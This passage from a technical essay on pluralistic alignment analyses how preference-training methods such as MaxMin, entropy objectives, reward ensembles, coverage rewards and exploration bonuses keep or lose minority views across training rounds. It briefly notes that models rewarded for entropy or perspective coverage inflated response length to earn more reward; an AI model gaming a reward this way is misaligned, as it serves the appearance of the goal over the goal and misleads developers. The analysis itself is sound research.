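2. Refit each reward model to the raters assigned to it, and repeat both steps until the assignments settle.
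3. Train the language model. At every update, find the group with the lowest average reward and train on that group's reward.

Suppose two groups each value their own answer at 1 and the other group's at 0. Each group's average is then its answer's share of the outputs, so the lower average is highest when each answer has half, whether the minority makes up 40% of raters or 1%. As the minority's answer becomes rarer, its supporters' average falls and the next updates favour it more. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection, one of the few kinds of selection that maintain variety.

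In theory, it would also survive repeated rounds. If the minority's answer starts at 1% and β is 1, the optimum after one round is 2.7%. Each reset of the reference model then raises the answer's share further, to 50% by the fifth round. These resets speed up the answer's recovery, though they normally speed up its loss.

Half of all answers is a large share for a group of 1%, and a group of raters who enjoyed abuse would have the same claim to it. The result also depends on comparing rewards between groups, but pairwise choices determine each group's rewards only up to an added constant. Adding two points to all of the minority's rewards would not change any rater's choices, but the minority would then never count as the worst off, and the model would always give the majority's answer.

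Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin on GPT-2 writing film reviews, where 80% of simulated raters wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive reviews that were too long, while MaxMin produced short, positive ones. A short, positive review satisfies both groups, so their preferences did not really conflict.

The larger test used a seven-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. When the majority was ten times as large as the minority, a single reward model predicted the minority's choices 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. The language model trained on a mixture with the same ratio beat its starting version in 45.1% of comparisons judged by the minority's preferences. MaxMin raised this to 60.0% without making results worse for the majority.

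However, the MaxMin model seems to have learned from two groups of equal size. A single reward trained on equal groups reached 52.0%, so about half of the 15-point gain may come from balanced data. The evaluation also used only 50 prompts, so chance could move a win rate by about seven points. The test shows that the minority's preference had an effect after one round of training, but win rates don't show how often the model gave the minority's answer.

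### When the worst-off group has little data

A group's reward model is limited by the ratings it is trained on, and a small group supplies few. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with smaller and smaller minorities. They found that under MaxMin the two groups' scores came close to parity only when the minority share was at least about 20%.

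In their alternative, each group's reward is a weighted mix of features that all groups share. Everyone's ratings are used to learn the features, and a group's own ratings only have to determine its weights. The table shows the average score by the minority's standard on two tasks. In the maths task, the minority wanted explanations that use guiding questions, while the majority mostly wanted short ones.

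| Minority share of ratings | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

A MaxMin model trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on maths, so neither method came close to what perfect knowledge of the minority would allow. Sharing features helped most when the minority was very small, but on maths it did slightly worse than plain MaxMin once the minority reached 15%.

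The shared features come mainly from the majority's ratings, so they may miss something a minority cares about if nobody else's choices reflect it. The paper's error bound depends only on the total number of ratings, but a group's own weights cannot be estimated if the group has hardly any ratings, however many other people supply. The tests covered one round, with group membership known in advance.

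### Matching the vote

MaxMin aims for equal satisfaction. Other objectives aim to give each answer as often as people prefer it. Xiao and colleagues, whose work on preference collapse came up earlier, looked for a regulariser R that would make the trained model reproduce the reward model's preferences exactly. They wrote the objective for a single prompt as

$$\max_\pi \sum_i \pi_i\,\big(r_i + R(\pi_i)\big)$$

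Setting the derivative to zero gives (πR)′ = −r − λ, where λ keeps the probabilities summing to 1. A model that matches the preferences has π proportional to e^r, so r equals log π plus a constant. Substituting this and differentiating again gives (πR)″ = −1/π. The solution is R = −log π, apart from terms that do not affect the optimum. The average of −log π is the entropy, so the objective becomes reward plus entropy, with no reference model and no weight to tune.

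With a 60/40 vote, the optimal model gives the minority's answer 40% of the time. This holds in every round, no matter how rare the answer was before, because the optimum does not depend on the previous model.

In practice, the method produced unreadable text. The perplexity of OPT-1.3B rose to about 2,344, compared with 7 after standard RLHF. There are vastly more meaningless strings than meaningful ones, and an entropy reward encourages the model to spread probability over all of them. Xiao and colleagues therefore restored the ordinary KL penalty, with β at 1, for text whose probability under the reference model falls below a cut-off, and kept the entropy term for the rest.

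This repair removes the protection for rare answers, where it matters most. Suppose the reference model gives the minority's answer 1% of the time and the cut-off is 10%. With a 60/40 vote, the trained model gives that answer 0.66% of the time, almost the same as the 0.67% under standard RLHF with β at 1. If the developer resets the reference each round, the answer loses another third of its share each time. An answer above the cut-off would stay at 40%. The experiments used cut-offs between 10% and 50%, far above the probability of any whole paragraph, so the rule presumably applied word by word.

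The repaired method reduced the divergence from the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. But Llama's answers also grew from 108 to 254 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the reported entropy, apparently an average per token, fell from 1.05 to 0.79. A model rewarded for the entropy of a whole response can earn more by writing longer answers, without offering a wider range of views. The test also covered only one round of training and a single reward model's preferences, and the researchers did not measure any group's share of the answers.

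### Separate weights for variety and for the reference

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but split the KL penalty into its two parts. One part, with weight α, rewards entropy. The other, with weight β, charges the model for text that the reference model finds unlikely. For two answers, one of which a share p of raters prefers, the optimum is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\; p^{1/\alpha}$$

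In ordinary RLHF and DPO, α equals β. Setting α to 1 avoids exaggerating the vote, although the reference model still has some influence.

The formula has a consequence for repeated rounds that the paper does not discuss. If α is larger than β, only the fraction β/α of the reference model's log-odds carries over to the next round. Losses from repeated resets then build up to a limit instead of continuing forever. The limiting log-odds are v/(α − β), where v is the log-odds of the vote. The table applies this to a 60/40 vote, with β at 0.1, both answers equally common at the start, and the reference reset every round:

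| Entropy weight α | Minority's answer after round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard) | 1.7% | 0.03% | practically zero | zero |
| 0.12 | 3.3% | 0.2% | 0.0005% | practically zero |
| 0.2 | 11.6% | 4.6% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 40% | 39% | 39% | 39% |

A small increase in α therefore only delays the loss, while doubling it keeps the answer at or above 1.7%. Slocum and colleagues tried values up to 1.1 and found that the text stayed mostly readable but quality declined. They recommend a setting between the standard one and full proportionality, partly because some disagreement among raters is noise.

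Their clearest benefit was on the hardest school maths problems. A seven-billion-parameter model with α at 0.11 solved 58.3% of them at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 48.8% for DPO and 54.1% for DPO at a slightly higher sampling temperature. With α at 0.12, the figure fell to 43.1%. On problems of medium difficulty, DPO did better than either setting of α. Results on hard problems were mixed when both methods used a sampling rule that drops very unlikely words.

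The researchers also collected 32 responses to each of 60 political statements. With α at 0.2, the responses varied more in their level of agreement than DPO's did, and they were more coherent than DPO's responses at a high temperature. The researchers did not compare this spread with the opinions of real people, so the test shows more variety after one round but does not show whether each view had the right share.

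*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) keeps several reward functions instead of one. For every pair of answers, the share of reward functions that score A higher should equal the share of raters who prefer A. If 60% of raters prefer A, six functions out of ten should score it higher. Each function trains its own model, and a system that picks one of the ten models at random for each request gives the minority's answer about 40% of the time. Repeated rounds of training would do less harm than with a single reward. Each model would move closer to the answers its own reward function scores highest, but the overall split would stay the same as long as the ten models were kept separate in every round.

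The method needs no information about who the raters are, but matching the votes on each pair does not determine which views belong together. If 30% of raters favour one side on diet and 30% favour one side on war, the same three functions could reflect both minority views, or six different functions could reflect one each. A combination of views that real people hold might therefore not appear in any of the models. The paper's experiments test how well the reward functions match the votes, not what repeated training does to the models.

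### Rewarding a response that covers every view

Under the Overton target, the minority's view should appear in every reply alongside the others. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) reward this directly. Each training question comes with a list of at least five perspectives. A similarity model matches each perspective with at most one sentence of the response, and the reward is mainly the fraction of perspectives matched. Smaller rewards discourage repetition and keep the format consistent.

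This coverage reward ignores popularity, so a view on a list of ten earns the same whether 1% or 50% of people hold it. Without the smaller reward for distinct perspectives, responses kept getting longer during training, because adding text was an easy way to find more matches. When this second reward was made as large as the coverage reward, coverage fell from 54.6 to 43.7 on questions with five perspectives.

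The coverage score is a separate model's average estimate of the probability that a response expresses the listed perspectives. A three-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 27.2 before training, when the prompt asked for several perspectives, and 46.7 after training, when it did not. GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 when asked for several perspectives. But the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions. On a benchmark from another source, scored from 0 to 1, training raised the Qwen model's score only from 0.326 to 0.359, and GPT-5.4 had the highest score, 0.441.

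This is the most direct evidence that training can make a single model present minority views by default. Its weakness is the list of perspectives, which a language model wrote and people reviewed. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that these perspectives may lean towards the values of majority groups. A view that is not on the list earns no coverage reward, so what happens to it will depend on drift or its association with other traits.

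The training was also a single run with a fixed list. In later rounds, a fixed list would keep rewarding the same views even if the model had begun to neglect them. But if the developer had the latest model write a new list each round, any view the model had lost would soon be missing from the reward too.

### Exploration as a counterpart of mutation

Populations also regain variants through mutation, which creates them at a low rate whether or not they are useful. The closest counterpart in training is exploration, meaning any term in the reward or loss that keeps a model's answers spread out, such as the entropy terms above. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculated how strong such a term has to be to prevent collapse.

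The reward in their work comes from test-time reinforcement learning, not human preference. This method samples a group of answers to a problem without a known solution and rewards those that agree with the majority, which is the opposite of what happens in MaxMin.

In the simplest version, an answer's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and exploration pulls all n possible answers towards equal shares with strength c. If one answer leads with share M and the others split the rest equally, the two forces balance when

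$$c = \frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M)$$

The right-hand side is 1/n when all answers are equally common and reaches its maximum, n/(4(n − 1)), when the leader has half. These two values are the lower and upper thresholds. For ten answers they are 0.10 and 0.28:

- Below 0.10, the model always ends up committed to one answer.
- Above 0.28, it always returns to equal shares.
- Between them, the outcome depends on where it starts.

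Takeover by one answer is therefore easiest to prevent early. To stop an answer with a 20% share from taking over, c has to exceed 0.18, and at a 30% share it has to exceed 0.23. Once the leading answer has half of the output, c has to exceed 0.28 to dislodge it, almost three times what would have been enough at the start. These thresholds depend on the reward, however. With ten answers and groups of 16, the majority reward used in practice has thresholds of about 0.36 and 0.77.

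In this model, the other answers remain at low shares after commitment. With c at 0.09, the leader settles at 91% and each of the other nine answers at about 1%, because new copies replace the ones that selection removes, which geneticists call mutation–selection balance. Above the upper threshold, every answer has a 10% share, regardless of people's preferences. Exploration can keep a minority's answer present, but the answer's share does not reflect how many people want it.

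For language models, Hwang and Hwang used a bonus equal to minus the logarithm of an answer's share within its group. Suppose a group of eight contains seven copies of the leading answer and one different answer, and the leading answer's reward is higher by 1. The different answer's bonus is higher by log 7, or about 1.95, so its total score is higher if the bonus's coefficient is above 1/1.95, or about 0.51.

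GRPO usually divides the rewards in a group by their standard deviation, which is 0.33 in this group, so the division triples the leading answer's advantage. To reverse a collapse, a bonus added after the division has to be about three times as large as one added before it. A KL penalty in GRPO also bypasses the division, so its effective strength changes during training even when β stays the same.

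They tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 128 competition problems from MATH-500, chosen so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. After 200 updates without the bonus, 66% to 79% of the initially undecided problems had collapsed onto one answer. When the bonus was applied before the division with a coefficient of 0.6, at most 2% had collapsed in any of six runs. When it was applied after the division with the same coefficient, 62% to 77% had collapsed.

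The model trained with the bonus found at least one correct answer in 32 attempts on 71.0% of problems, compared with 56.1% without the bonus. But a single attempt was right only 36.5% of the time, compared with 48.1% without it, so a developer who looked only at single attempts would conclude that the bonus did harm. When another model picked the best of 32 answers, accuracy was 56.9% with the bonus, 52.6% without it, and 60.3% for the untrained model, so the bonus prevented only part of the accuracy loss from training.

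Hwang and Hwang also prove that a reward and exploration term that treat all answers alike cannot change the answers' ranking. If two answers ever had equal probability, the updates would treat them identically and they would stay equal, so neither can overtake the other. Such exploration can therefore keep a minority answer available, whether it is right or wrong, but it cannot make a correct minority answer the most common one.

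The ranking result does not carry over to human preferences, because raters do not treat all answers alike. If they consistently disfavour an answer, its share settles where exploration adds as much as training removes, as in the earlier formula for fresh text. With ten possible answers, each receives a tenth of what exploration adds. Open-ended text has practically unlimited possibilities, so each view receives almost nothing and most of what exploration adds is nonsense, as Xiao and colleagues found. Exploration is most promising where the developer can list the alternatives.

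Each of the 200 updates learns from the model's latest samples, so this test resembles repeated rounds of preference training more closely than any other here. But no one collected new preferences between updates, and the variants were answers to maths problems.

### What separation protects

All the remedies so far, except the calibrated ensembles, are meant to keep variety within one model. Conservationists can also divide a population, which changes how drift works.

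Suppose a developer can train either one chain on 3,000 answers per round or ten separate chains on 300 each. According to the earlier drift calculations, a variant with a 1% share is as likely to disappear from the large chain within ten rounds as from all ten small ones. Dividing the data therefore doesn't change the chance that the variant survives in at least one model, but about six of the ten small models lose it.

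Over a very long time, the divided chains keep more variants in total than a single chain does. Without new variants, drift eventually leaves every chain with only one, but separate chains do not all end up with the same one. If they started from the twelve-variant model used earlier, ten isolated chains would keep about three variants between them on average, while a single chain would keep one. Because each of the ten models would have only one variant, users would benefit only if they could reach the model that kept the variant they want.

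Keeping models separate protects less well against selection. If all ten chains use the same reward, they all lose the answers that score lower under it. Separation protects a minority's answer from selection only if the minority's model uses a different reward that doesn't put that answer at a disadvantage.

### Reward models for particular groups

A reward model trained on one group's ratings may not learn the preferences that distinguish that group. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a general reward model on ratings from each of seven countries, including Chile, Israel and Mexico. The paper tested each version on all of its country's preferences, and again on the subset it counted as country-specific, identified by disagreement with the general model.

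| Training method | All preferences | Country-specific preferences |
|---|---|---|
| General model, no country data | 58.6% | not reported |
| All of the country's ratings | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Only ratings that disagree with the general model | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Only disagreements, with strong ones counting less | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| The same method after tuning | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Models given ordinary fine-tuning scored better overall but still got nearly three quarters of the country-specific preferences wrong. Training only on disagreements improved results on those preferences, but the resulting models did worse than chance on the country's preferences as a whole.

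The low scores are partly due to disagreements that are slips or personal quirks, which even a perfect model of a country's typical taste would get wrong. Partly for this reason, Oh and colleagues give strong disagreements less weight. But a slip can't be told apart from a deeply held minority view using the ratings alone, and this rule discounts both. When they applied the weighting without the filter, accuracy on country-specific preferences fell to 18.2%.

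The version with the highest overall score was hardly better on country-specific preferences than ordinary fine-tuning. A developer who chose between these methods by overall accuracy would therefore pick one that captures little of what is distinctive about the country's preferences. The tests covered only reward models, so they do not show how often a language model trained with these reward models would express a country's distinctive views, whether after one round of training or several.

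Personalised models take the division further, down to individual users. Oh and colleagues describe two such methods. PAL represents each user as a weighted combination of typical preference profiles, and VPL summarises a user's choices in a hidden variable. Both can adapt to users who belong to no obvious group. According to Oh and colleagues, researchers have tested such methods mostly on synthetic preferences or images, and have reported averages over users. Those averages could hide poor results for people with unusual tastes.

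### Averaging models or choosing between them

A developer with several specialised models can average their weights into one model, or keep them all and route each request to the most suitable one. A single averaged model needs fewer resources to run, but averaging can undo the separation. If two models start from the same weights and only one learns a skill, their average contains half of the weight change that produced the skill.

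Gilestro's merging tests show this dilution. Averaging the parent models weakened skills that only one of them had, and routing did better on hard tasks. The damage grew when lineages merged repeatedly, as in the six-generation experiment described earlier. That experiment is one of the few tests of a remedy over several generations, and its results support keeping models separate. However, the models were learning skills with checkable answers rather than conflicting preferences.

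Averaging two models' weights blends everything they learned, unlike interbreeding between animal populations, where offspring inherit whole gene variants and a rare one can pass to later generations intact. Mixing the two models' text would be closer to migration, because each example stays whole.

Fu and colleagues used Modular Pluralism, an existing system that keeps models separate, for comparison. Six models trained on different communities' texts each comment on a question, and another model summarises the comments. The summary can lose a view even if a community's model expressed it. The system scored 39.2 for coverage, below the 46.7 of the single small model trained to cover many perspectives, but the comparison favours the single model because its training questions came from the same dataset as the test.

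### The costs of separation

To keep models separate, a developer first has to decide which people to group together. MaxMin's clustering recovered the right groups within four iterations, but there were only two groups, both simulated by GPT-4, and the researchers gave the algorithm that number in advance. Real people can agree about religion and disagree about politics, so one grouping may not suit every question.

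Dividing people more finely quickly reduces the data for each group. Seven attributes with two values each define 128 groups, so the 1,394 raters in the PRISM dataset would average about eleven per group. With so few people, chance would have a large effect on which preferences each group's reward model included.

Every group also has its own minorities, and standard training exaggerates the majority's preference within a group just as it does in a whole population. Training a separate model for each group therefore recreates the problem within each group, and the dissenters may be harder to notice because the system appears to serve their group.

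Routing errors also reduce the benefit. In the earlier stew recipe example, perfect routing gives users an average utility of 0.68, compared with 0.60 if everyone receives the recipe without pork. If the error rate is the same in both groups, routing must be correct more than 71% of the time to do better than that single recipe. Below that, most of the loss falls on the people who avoid pork.

Even accurate routing can confine people to a profile. Someone classed as religious might receive only religious advice about grief, and would not learn that others who ask the same question get different answers. If the system showed that person only answers it predicted they would like, a change of mind would be hard to detect, and their later ratings would seem to confirm the profile. Letting users see their profile and switch to another would reduce this risk, and their switches would show the developer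 where the groups were wrong.
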